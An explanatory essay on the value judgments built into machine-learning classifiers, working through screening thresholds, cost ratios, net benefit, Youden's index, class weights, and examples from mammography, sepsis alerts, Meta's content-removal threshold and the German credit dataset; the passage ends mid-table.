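# Hidden value judgments in well-specified machine learning tasks

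## What a classification task consists of, and what counts as a value judgment

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. It might sort scans into those with and without a tumour, loan applicants into likely and unlikely defaulters, or online posts into toxic and harmless. In machine learning, engineers collect examples whose category someone has already recorded, and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its answers match the recorded ones closely enough, so the engineers don't write the sorting rule by hand. A task is well specified once they have fixed its inputs, the recorded answers and the measure of success, after which only optimisation seems to remain.

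A value judgment is a judgment about what is good, bad, fair or important, rather than about what is true. Such judgments clearly influence which machine learning systems people build. People build tumour detectors, for example, because they care about health. The disputed question is whether any value judgment remains inside a task once it is well specified. The answer matters to hospitals and banks. It also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values, because one proposal for keeping AI safe is to give it only narrow, technical-looking tasks.

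### From a population to an action

Every classifier starts from a population, the set of people or things it will be applied to. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) catalogues the choices behind such systems. One of its running examples is a tool that predicts for a judge whether an arrested person, if released, will commit a crime or miss a court date. The tool's population is the people the police have arrested, so even if it treats them all alike, it can carry forward unfairness in whom the police arrest.

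The builders then choose features (the measurements the model receives about each case) and a label (the answer recorded for each training example, which the model learns to reproduce). Most labels are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the builders want to know. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a study of 22,673 breast screenings, reports 115 cancers found at screening and 15 more diagnosed within a year of a mammogram judged unsuspicious. A label based only on the cancers found at screening would record those 15 women as healthy.

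To train a model, the builders pick a loss function, a formula that assigns a penalty to each error, and an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. They usually try several kinds of model, compare them on data held back from training, and keep the one that does best on a chosen metric. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) lists several common metrics, including accuracy and the rate of false positives (cases wrongly flagged).

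The finished model gives each new case a score, a number that people often read as a probability. Suresh and Guttag point out that if users want a yes or a no, someone must still choose a threshold, the score above which a case counts as positive. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) separates the classifier's output, such as "malignant tumour", from the consequential decision that a doctor makes after reading it, such as ordering further tests. The list of actions available to the decision-maker is also a choice. A judge who can only release, set bail or detain cannot offer text-message reminders of court dates or help with childcare, and Mitchell and colleagues observe that mathematical tests of fairness do not assess whether any action on the list is acceptable.

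People make choices at nearly every step of a classification task. Only fitting the model to the data is automatic, and even that uses a loss function that someone chose. But a choice need not be a value judgment, as when an engineer chooses a file format.

### A screening test for 10,000 people

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. A model scores everyone, and the clinic can set the threshold low (setting A) or high (setting B).

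| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged (hits) | 90 | 70 |
| Ill and passed over (false negatives, or misses) | 10 | 30 |
| Healthy and flagged (false positives, or false alarms) | 990 | 198 |
| Healthy and cleared | 8,910 | 9,702 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| Positive predictive value | 8.3% | 26.1% |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test flags, 90 out of 100 in setting A. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears, 8,910 out of 9,900 in setting A. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are ill. Setting A flags 1,080 people, of whom 90 are ill, so a person with a positive result has an 8.3% chance of having the disease. In setting B the chance is 70 out of 268, or 26.1%.

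These percentages look low for a test that is right about 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy. The explanation is the base rate, the share of the population that is truly positive (in medicine, the prevalence), which here is 1%. With 99 healthy people for every ill one, even a modest error rate among the healthy produces far more false alarms than there are hits. Bayes' rule puts this in a formula:

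positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

For setting A this gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3% again. People find the calculation hard. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* cites a meta-analysis in which 76% of participants, including medical professionals, got a positive predictive value wrong.

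Calibration is a property of the scores. If a model is calibrated, about 20% of the cases it scores at 20% turn out positive. The table allows a coarse check. Both settings use the same scores, so the 268 people flagged in setting B are also among the 1,080 flagged in setting A. Between the two thresholds are 812 people, of whom 20 (2.5%) are ill. Below both thresholds are 8,920 people, of whom 10 (about 0.1%) are ill. A calibrated model would give these three groups average scores of about 26%, 2.5% and 0.1%. If a calibrated model's scores were all halved, it would still rank people in the same order, and the clinic could flag exactly the same people by halving its thresholds, but anyone who read a score as a probability would underestimate the risk by half. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, stresses that ranking cases well and being calibrated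 are independent.

The figures are invented but plausible. *The screening value of mammography for breast cancer*, an overview of 28 systematic reviews, gives sensitivities from 55% to 91% and specificities from 84% to 97%, so setting B's figures are slightly better than is realistic. The mammography study with 22,673 screenings found about five cancers per 1,000 women, so a base rate of 1% is, if anything, high.

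Moving from setting A to setting B spares 792 healthy people a false alarm and leaves 20 more ill people undetected. We can calculate these numbers from the table, but we can't use it to determine whether the exchange is a good one.

### Epistemic and non-epistemic values

Philosophers of science distinguish epistemic values, which concern finding the truth, from non-epistemic values, such as health, profit or fairness, which do not bear on whether a claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* lists predictive accuracy, scope, explanatory power, simplicity and coherence with accepted theories as epistemic, or cognitive, values.

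Epistemic values can conflict, and then someone has to weigh them. For example, a researcher fitting a curve to data may have to choose between a complicated curve that passes close to every point and a simple one that misses some. Most philosophers regard that sort of judgment as harmless to objectivity. They worry about non-epistemic values, so many have defended the value-free ideal, the view that these values should play no part in the core of scientific inference, which is gathering evidence and accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Under this ideal, the clinic may care about health when it decides to build a test and when it treats patients, but not when it judges who is ill.

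People who build classifiers routinely make judgments about epistemic values. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) distinguishes two kinds. Builders have to specify a value, as when they decide whether a model that "uses few resources" is one that takes little time, few arithmetic operations or few passes through the data. They also have to choose between values, such as representativeness and data quality. A medical dataset that represents the whole population may have to include records from an underserved area, and those records may have many gaps.

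That last example shows that the line is hard to draw. Representativeness makes a model more accurate for the people it will be used on, and it also determines who gets good predictions. The philosopher Helen Longino has argued that even simplicity can be political. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, borrow one of her examples, in which a biology that treats all humans as versions of a man is simpler than one with several archetypes. There are still clear cases on either side of the line. The 20 extra patients whom setting B misses matter because illness is bad for people, which is not a concern about truth.

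### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who calls a technical task "value-laden" may mean that people chose the task because of their values, that a step within it requires a value judgment, that people disagree about this judgment, or that the judgment is hidden. Writers often fail to distinguish these claims and so treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

People choose tasks for value reasons, and this is hardly controversial. Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, calls the general point fairly trivial, noting that societies rightly spend more on studying human diseases than koala diseases. The point would hold for the clinic's test even if everything after the decision to build it were arithmetic.

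The claim that a step inside the task needs a value judgment is much stronger, and it is also ambiguous. Ward distinguishes four ways a value can relate to a choice: it can justify the choice, motivate it, causally influence it, or be something in the world that the choice promotes or harms. Suppose an engineer leaves the clinic's threshold at the software's default without ever thinking about patients. Concern for health did not motivate this choice, but the choice still affects health because it determines who goes undiagnosed, and anyone defending it would soon have to discuss missed illness and needless alarm. "The threshold is value-laden" is therefore false if it means that a value motivated the choice, but true if it means that the choice affects something of value. The claim most worth testing is that facts and epistemic values alone cannot justify one option over the others. Its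 best-known defence appeals to inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

A task can require a value judgment that few people dispute. Nearly everyone agrees that finding a treatable cancer early is good, but people disagree about how many false alarms an extra cancer found is worth. *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* cites a comparison of national programmes in which the share of women called back after a first mammogram ran from 1.4% in the Netherlands to 15% in the United States. Setting A would call back 10.8% and setting B 2.7%, both within that range. Some of the spread may come from differences between the women or between the radiologists, so on its own it is weak evidence about values. It does show that competent programmes don't all converge on a single setting.

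A value judgment can be contested without being hidden. Many screening programmes publish target recall rates to balance cancers found against false alarms, and anyone who dislikes the target can criticise it. An engineer who leaves a classifier's default setting unchanged makes the same kind of judgment, or lets the software's makers do it, but leaves no stated choice for others to criticise. Whether a judgment is hidden depends on how people work and what they write down. Better documentation would make the judgment visible but would not remove it.

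### Biases and mistakes

Some faults in algorithms have little to do with values, though public criticism tends to blame them all on "biased data". Ratti mentions networks that classify images as cancer or non-cancer using non-medical information accidentally included in the images. This is a plain mistake, and people with different values will agree that it needs fixing.

Mitchell and colleagues use "statistical bias" to mean a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is. For example, courts can observe new arrests before trial only among defendants whom a judge released, so a model trained on those defendants may predict less accurately for those who were detained. Such a mismatch is also a fault by purely epistemic standards, although it can do great harm.

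A value judgment is a choice that would remain even if the data were perfect. Suresh and Guttag report that women headed 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched that figure, but more data could not settle whether it should. Mitchell and colleagues describe a pretrial tool whose designers, citing fairness, stopped counting missed court dates after a set period. They were deciding how long a missed date should count against someone, not correcting an error in the record.

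One has to identify a fault before trying to repair it. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles because the data contain too few women. She adds pictures of women and the detector improves. Her colleague has a program that rates female job candidates as less suitable, and he also adds more women to his data. His program doesn't improve, because its labels are human ratings of candidates and new ratings from the same source are skewed against women in the same way.

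### How the field has described its own aims

Machine learning researchers long presented their goals as technical, and a small literature has examined that habit. Dotan and Milli studied the rise of deep learning, the use of models built from many layers of simple units. People usually trace this rise to ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs. The best error rate was 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a deep learning model, AlexNet, reached 16.4%, about ten points better than the runner-up, and within two years nearly every entrant used deep learning. Deep learning models had won four other computer vision contests in the sixteen months before AlexNet's win, but those wins had no such effect. ImageNet stood out partly because of its size, with over a million images where its main predecessor had about 20,000. Dotan and Milli argue that along with the new method the field adopted a new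 standard, performance given abundant data and computing power, and that this standard favours rich institutions and is hard to reconcile with protecting privacy and the environment. Their argument is convincing about the field's priorities, but AlexNet's error rate on those photographs is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's values.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examines 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. Half a dozen annotators marked every property that a paper presented as desirable, so "value" here covers epistemic values as well as moral ones. They found 59 values. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89% and efficiency in 84%. No paper mentioned justice or autonomy, 68% mentioned no societal need, and 98% did not mention possible harm. The papers date from 2008, 2009, 2018 and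 2019, so the result describes the field's past. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on which values a paper expressed.

A later study used a cruder method and found a similar pattern. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), Jiang, August and colleagues ran word-list classifiers over 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 and found that AI subfields such as computer vision stress performance, generalizability and novelty. Both studies measure what researchers write, and a researcher may care about patients without saying so in an abstract. Some researchers also dissented, and the preface to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states that machine learning "has always been political".

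Most of this evidence concerns which tasks researchers pursue and praise, so it bears on the trivial claim. But one observation by Birhane and colleagues concerns the task itself. The papers they read measured performance by averaging correctness over individual predictions, with equal weight for each. They call this value-laden because it can neglect people who are rare in the data. In the clinic's data, those people are the ill. When every answer counts equally, setting A is correct for about 90% of the 10,000 people, setting B for about 97.7%, and a program that clears everyone without looking at any scans for about 99%.

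## Choosing the threshold for a yes or no

Suppose a model gives a calibrated probability p that a person is ill, and the clinic has to decide whether to flag that person. Flagging is a mistake if the person is healthy, and the chance of that is 1 − p. The expected cost of flagging is therefore (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Passing the person over is a mistake if the person is ill, so its expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Flagging has the lower expected cost when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, or, after rearranging, when

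p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The fraction on the right is the best threshold. Each cost compares a mistake with the correct decision about the same person, so C_FN is how much worse off an ill person is when the clinic misses them than when it flags them. For an untreatable, deadly disease, early detection may help so little that C_FN is close to zero.

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is as bad as 99, the threshold is 1%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states the same result as a theorem. If the penalties for the two errors are scaled to add up to one, the best threshold on a calibrated model equals the penalty for a false alarm.

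In the 10,000-person example, moving from setting A to setting B adds 20 misses and removes 792 false alarms, or 39.6 for each extra miss. Setting B is better only if a miss is less bad than 39.6 false alarms. That ratio corresponds to a threshold of 1/40.6, or about 2.5%, which is also the share of ill people among the 812 whom A flags and B does not. The two figures match because those 812 people are the only ones the settings treat differently. A clinic that thinks a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms should choose A, and one that puts the figure at 10 should choose B. More data on the test might change the 39.6, but each clinic would still have to judge how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

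The formula gives the same weight to every miss, although missing an aggressive tumour is worse than missing a slow-growing one. It also doesn't account for differences between patients. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where men may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad it is to live with the side effects of treatment. A clinic that uses one threshold weighs misses against false alarms in the same way for all of them.

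### Net benefit

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into clinical medicine in 1975, when they worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. In 1980 they extended the method to cases where the doctor can also order a test, which have two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

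In 2006 the statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin turned the idea into a way of comparing prediction models, decision curve analysis. It rests on a quantity called net benefit, whose formula Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, trace back to Peirce in 1884:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

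Here n is the number of people and t is the threshold probability. The term t / (1 − t) equals C_FP / C_FN, so it converts false alarms into the same unit as hits. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one hit. For the clinic, net benefit per 10,000 people is as follows.

| Threshold | Cost ratio | Setting A | Setting B | Flag everyone | Flag no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 80 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
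| About 2.5% | 39.6 | 65 | 65 | −150 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | −20 | 48 | −1,000 | 0 |

Setting A has the higher net benefit at a threshold of 1%, and setting B does at 10%, where A is worse than not screening at all. A decision curve extends this comparison by applying each threshold in a range to a model's scores and plotting the resulting net benefit. If one model's curve is higher at every threshold a reasonable person might hold, people can agree on the model without agreeing on how to weigh false positives against missed cases. If the curves cross within that range, the choice of model depends on that weighting.

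Such disagreements occur in practice. Doctors can offer tamoxifen to women at raised risk of breast cancer, and Flores and colleagues list three cut-offs for doing so: a historical standard of 1.66%, the 2% common in the literature, and the 3% that the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends. By the formula, these correspond to cost ratios of about 59, 49 and 32. A woman with an estimated risk of 2.5% would qualify under the first two but not the third. Part of the disagreement may be factual, since experts can differ about how well the drug works and how often it causes harm. Even if they agreed on these facts, they would still have to decide how many women may take the drug needlessly for each woman it could help.

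### Rules that look neutral

Many programs count a case as positive when its score is above 50%. If the score is calibrated, this threshold is best only if a false positive and a false negative are equally bad. Flores and colleagues point out that using it in criminal sentencing would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which most legal systems reject. In the clinic, a threshold of 50% would flag even fewer people than setting B, because the 268 people B flags have an average probability of only 26%.

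Youden's index is a more sophisticated rule, and medical researchers often use it. It is defined as

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

and the researcher picks the threshold at which J is highest. This looks even-handed, as sensitivity and specificity get equal weight. But in the clinic sensitivity is a share of 100 ill people and specificity is a share of 9,900 healthy ones. One more miss lowers J by 1/100, while one more false alarm lowers it by 1/9,900, so the index counts a miss as 99 times as bad. Setting A has an index of 0.80 and setting B 0.68, the same ranking as net benefit gives at a threshold of 1%.

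In general, Youden's index treats a missed case as (1 − base rate) / base rate times as bad as a false alarm. If 10% of the population had the disease, this ratio would fall from 99 to 9, though missing a case would be just as harmful. The index thus makes the value of finding a case depend on how rare the disease is and ignores how serious it is.

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* used Youden's index to set the cut-off for an AI system that reads mammograms. The data contained 130 cancers in 22,673 screenings, so using the index implies that one missed cancer is as bad as about 173 false alarms. At that cut-off, the system flagged 18.6% of screenings, with a sensitivity of 83.8% and a specificity of 81.8%. If every flag led to a recall, the recall rate would exceed even the 15% reported for first mammograms in the United States. Anyone defending the cut-off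 would have to defend the 173-to-1 ratio, though a researcher can use the index without believing that ratio is right or having considered it.

### Thresholds set by capacity

Some organisations avoid choosing a probability threshold and instead flag as many cases as they can handle. A clinic with 500 follow-up appointments might flag the 500 people with the highest scores. Only the ranking matters for this purpose, so the scores don't need to be calibrated.

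Flagging a fixed number of people still implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. Suppose the 500th person has a 4% chance of being ill. By flagging that person but not someone with a slightly lower score, the clinic acts as if a miss were as bad as 24 false alarms. If the disease became twice as common, the clinic would still flag 500 people, but the 500th would be more likely to be ill. The implied ratio would then fall, even though nobody had changed their mind about the harm of a missed case.

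This may be unavoidable where the limit is physical and immediate, as with beds in an intensive care unit. Flores and colleagues add the condition that more people must stand to benefit than there are places. If only 300 people in the clinic's population had a high enough risk to gain from follow-up, flagging the top 5% would, on average, do the other 200 people flagged more harm than good. Over a longer period, capacity is also a choice. A health service that hires more radiologists can use a lower threshold, so a cost ratio that seems to come from a shortage may come from an earlier budget decision.

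### Cut-offs in mammography and sepsis alerts

*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* compares one AI system, at two cut-offs, with human readers. The images included 318 breasts with cancer, and the average human reader detected 278 of them (87.5%). At the developer's recommended cut-off, a score of 10, the AI detected 282 (88.7%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers then lowered the cut-off to 4.5, where the AI's specificity equalled the humans', and the AI detected 293 (92.1%). This advantage over the humans is borderline when counted by breast (p = 0.051) and clearer when counted by lesion.

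A higher cut-off can't produce more false alarms than a lower one, so at 10 the AI must have matched or beaten the humans' specificity. A screening programme could therefore use the AI to find about as many cancers as now with no more false alarms, and perhaps fewer, or to find more cancers with the same number of false alarms. The developer's recommended setting leans towards the first option, and a hospital that installs the software without changing the setting accepts that preference.

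Pamova and colleagues deliberately made the opposite choice. They tested three AI systems on mammograms from 663,606 patients in Moscow, and their stated aim was to diagnose as many women with breast pathology as possible. With thresholds set by Youden's index, no system had a sensitivity above 72%. Their own method raised sensitivity to as much as 99%, but specificity fell as low as 48%, compared with a minimum of 75% under Youden's index. At worst, the AI would flag about half of healthy women. The abstract also reports a threefold reduction in false-positive rates, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in specificity. Although they call their criterion "net benefit", they replaced the standard formula with two modified ones and set the threshold where the resulting curves cross. This method builds in a preference for sensitivity without requiring anyone to state how many false alarms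 they would accept to avoid one missed cancer.

There is no settled procedure for these decisions. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) write that it is "presently unclear" how to set the threshold for systems that would rule out some mammograms to reduce radiologists' workload.

Choosing an alert threshold for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is also difficult because the same score can mean different things at different hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. All four used the second version of a model from the software company Epic, which scores patients from 0 to 100, and each had tuned it on its own past patients. To catch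 60% of sepsis cases, the alert threshold had to be 14 at one health system and 29, 35 and 37 at the others. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at those thresholds had sepsis, or roughly three to seven false alarms for each true one. Wong and colleagues chose 60% to represent a highly sensitive threshold, although it leaves four in ten cases without a timely alert and few people would call it sensitive in mammography.

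According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the score is not an absolute probability, and Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for initial evaluation but left the final choice to each health system. In the study by Wong and colleagues, that threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at the first health system and more than 60% at the other three. To apply the formula, a hospital must first find out what probability each score represents among its own patients.

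A single cut-off can also perform very differently across groups of findings within one hospital. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* found that an AI cut-off of 35 caught 88.7% of cancers among findings that radiologists considered more suspicious, but only 41.2% among those they considered mildly suspicious. The study recommends separate thresholds for the two groups. If the score is calibrated within each group, a lower threshold for the milder findings means that a missed cancer counts for more in that group than in the other. If the score is too low for the milder findings, the lower threshold only corrects that error. The sensitivities alone don't show which is the case.

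### Meta's higher threshold for removing posts

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, announced that the automated filters on its platforms would "require much higher confidence before taking down content". He called this a trade-off and said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff". According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and one to two out of every ten removals may have been mistakes. In the clinic's terms, that would be a positive predictive value of 80% to 90%, averaged over all removals. Posts that had only just crossed the threshold were presumably removed by mistake more often, and a higher threshold leaves those posts up.

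Meta reported that by the end of March 2025 it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. Because the two ranges touch, the true increase could be anything from almost nothing to a third. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its work on reducing mistakes. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta put the fall in US mistakes at more than 75% and said its changes had caused a further rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook, which it then took steps to limit. This is the best evidence that the trade-off was real, since Meta had little reason to blame its own policy.

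Later figures are global, so they can't be compared directly with those for the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced precision, the share of removals that were correct, and put it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) showed a steady rate of mistakes except for a brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in twelve was still a mistake.

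In April 2025, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, said in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had not disclosed what human rights checks, if any, it had made beforehand. The Board asked Meta to assess whether less automated detection could have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in crisis. A single ratio for the whole platform does not account for whom each error harms.

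Meta's figures don't isolate the effect of a higher threshold, because the company also revised its rules on hateful conduct, began to wait for user reports before acting on less severe violations, switched off some faulty systems and added layers of review. The digital rights organisation SMEX argues that the figures from before and after January 2025 are not comparable, because the definitions of a violation changed. Prevalence might look stable partly because fewer posts count as violations. The number of mistakes can also fall simply because Meta removes fewer posts. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that Meta halved the amount of harmful content it removed automatically. If US removals fell by a similar proportion, mistakes could have halved without any improvement in accuracy.

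The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, avoided the problem of changing definitions by applying the same rules to both periods. As *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026) describes, its researchers collected nearly 8 million comments on Facebook posts by 100 members of the US House of Representatives, covering the six months before and after the change. They used an AI system to find comments likely to violate Meta's current policies. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000 and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen*. Both increases are much larger than any in Meta's own figures, though they concern politicians, who attract unusual amounts of abuse. The second period also coincided with the first months of a new presidency, when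 people may have been angrier at politicians anyway, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of that anger from those of Meta's decision.

Better data would not end the dispute. The US free-speech group FIRE welcomed the change, arguing that automated flagging will always produce false positives. FIRE could accept every number from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and still think the old threshold removed too much lawful speech. The Center could accept Meta's estimate of its own mistakes and still think the new threshold leaves up too many threats.

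### Thresholds set in the open

One might object that these value judgments are not hidden. Zuckerberg announced the trade-off publicly, and the Preventive Services Task Force publishes its 3% threshold. If an organisation openly sets a threshold as policy, the engineer who applies it is only following instructions.

The objection is right that Meta did not conceal its value judgment. Critics knew which way the company had moved and why, so they could argue with the decision. But disclosing a value judgment does not remove it, as with published recall targets, and the engineer avoids making it only because someone else already has.

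Disclosure can also be partial. Meta said that it had raised its thresholds, but its quarterly reports did not give the old or new levels, or how many threats left up it would accept for each innocent post spared. It wrote of striking "the right balance" between missing violations and making mistakes, which amounts to choosing how much weight to give each error without publishing the ratio. Even a published threshold can be hard to interpret. Few patients who learn that a guideline recommends tamoxifen above a risk of 3% will realise that this equates one missed chance of prevention with about 32 needless prescriptions. A woman who realises this and disagrees can ask her doctor about taking the drug at a risk of 2%, but a Facebook user who disagrees with Meta's threshold has no such option, because Meta applies the same filter for everyone who might see the post.

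## Unequal costs of errors in training and evaluation

A clinic can choose its threshold carefully and still use a model that someone trained and selected with a different cost ratio in mind, or with none. Judgments about the cost of errors enter earlier, through the loss function, any weights on the training examples, and the metric engineers use to choose between models, and these can imply different cost ratios. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) points out that the evaluation metric can differ from the loss function used in training, so a model trained for one cost ratio may score best on a metric that reflects another.

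### Accuracy and F1

In the 10,000-person example, clearing everyone produces 100 errors, setting B 228 and setting A 1,000. Clearing everyone therefore has the highest accuracy and setting A the lowest, since accuracy counts misses and false alarms equally. Flores and colleagues describe accuracy as the special case of net benefit in which the two errors are equally bad. Compared with clearing everyone, setting B finds 70 ill people and causes 198 false alarms, or about 2.8 for each person found. Anyone who thinks a miss is worse than 2.8 false alarms should prefer B to no screening, even though B is less accurate.

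The same assumption can shape the model itself. Elkan notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) that standard learning algorithms are designed for high accuracy and so, in effect, classify at a threshold of 50%. When all classes but one are rare, C4.5, a program for growing decision trees, often prunes its tree to a single rule that puts every case in the common class. In the clinic, that rule would clear every patient, and a doctor couldn't repair the model by lowering the threshold because all patients would have the same score.

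Researchers who distrust accuracy for rare conditions often report F1 instead:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Setting B has an F1 of 0.38, setting A 0.15, and clearing everyone 0. This ranking seems more sensible, but F1 also implies a cost ratio, and it oddly makes the harm of a missed illness depend on how good the model is. Flagging one more person raises F1 only if that person's chance of being ill is greater than half the current F1. At setting B the break-even point is 19%, which makes a miss as bad as about 4.3 false alarms. For a nearly perfect model, with an F1 close to 1, the break-even point is close to 50%, and a miss is only about as bad as one false alarm.

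### Class weights

Engineers can build a cost ratio into training by giving some examples more weight. Elkan proved a general formula for the weights. If an algorithm's cut-off is 50% and the clinic wants a threshold of t, each healthy example should count t / (1 − t) times as much as each ill one, which is 1/99 for a threshold of 1%. A model trained on the weighted data will give a score of about 50% to someone whose real risk is 1%, so the usual cut-off will flag that person.

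With those weights, the 9,900 healthy people in the clinic's data count for as much as the 100 ill ones. Engineers often balance their classes like this, by weighting, duplicating or discarding examples, because they expect algorithms to learn better from equal numbers. That reason has nothing to do with how bad each kind of error is, but if they then keep the 50% cut-off, they treat a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the same ratio that Youden's index implies. Balancing also makes the scores misleading, since a doctor who reads "50%" has no way of knowing that the patient's risk is 1%.

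Elkan argued that rebalancing had little effect on the Bayesian classifiers and decision trees of the time, and advised against it. A Bayesian classifier, for example, learns what each class looks like separately, so extra copies of ill patients change only its estimate of how common illness is. Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and then applying the cost ratio to the estimated probabilities, which keeps the value judgment in one place where people can find it.

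### The German credit matrix

Few public datasets come with a stated cost ratio. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), a set of 1,000 German loans, is an exception. Researchers still use it to test methods for fair lending, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists more than two dozen such studies. The dataset requires a cost matrix in which classing a bad customer as good costs 5, classing a good customer as bad costs 1, and correct answers cost 0. If default is the positive outcome, C_FN is 5 and C_FP is 1, so the best threshold is 1/(1 + 5), or about 16.7%. A bank that follows the matrix refuses anyone whose chance of default is higher than that.

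Under the matrix, a less accurate policy can have a lower total cost. Of the 1,000 borrowers, 700 repaid and 300 did not. Lending to all of them would be 70% accurate and cost 300 × 5, or 1,500. Refusing all of them would be 30% accurate but cost 700.

Elkan called this matrix erroneous. A bank that refuses an applicant has the same cash flow whether or not the applicant would have repaid, yet the matrix assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. In fact a repaid loan earns 1, a default loses 5 and a refusal changes nothing. In Elkan's example, one bank has four customers: one who repays, one who defaults, a good one it refused and a bad one it refused. Its assets change by −4. Another bank has four customers who all repay, so its assets change by +4. The difference is 8, but under the matrix it is 6. Elkan is right about the accounting, but the error doesn't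 affect which applicants to accept. With the corrected figures, lending to someone with default probability p earns (1 − p) − 5p on average, which is positive when p is below one in six, the same cutoff as under the original matrix. Both versions also rank lending policies in the same order for any fixed group of applicants. They differ only in comparisons between banks with different customers, as in Elkan's example.

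In practice, the scores may also not be real probabilities. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset, the loans date from 1973 to 1975 and bad ones are heavily oversampled. Suppose that 5% of the bank's actual borrowers defaulted, compared with 30% in the sample. A model trained on the sample would then give a score of one in six to a person whose real risk was about 2.4%. A bank that refused everyone above that score would treat a default as 41 times as bad as a lost customer, while believing the ratio was 5.

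### Whose costs the matrix counts

The repository's only justification for the matrix is that it is worse to class a bad customer as good than a good customer as bad, with no indication of for whom. The figures make most sense as the lender's costs, which are lost principal when a bad customer is approved and lost interest when a good one is refused. Even for a lender they are crude, because a default on a large loan costs more than one on a small loan. Elkan discusses credit card payments, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, so it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate.

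An applicant's interests differ from the lender's, but they aren't simply the opposite. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (Blandin and Kash, 2021) criticises definitions of fairness that treat approval as always good for the applicant, since someone who defaults may end up worse off than before. It recommends recording each applicant's welfare separately from the decision-maker's cost. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) does this for the German data, using values from earlier work. The table shows the dataset's matrix beside those values.

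| | Person would repay | Person would default |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the matrix if the bank lends | 0 | 5 |
| Cost in the matrix if the bank refuses | 1 | 0 |
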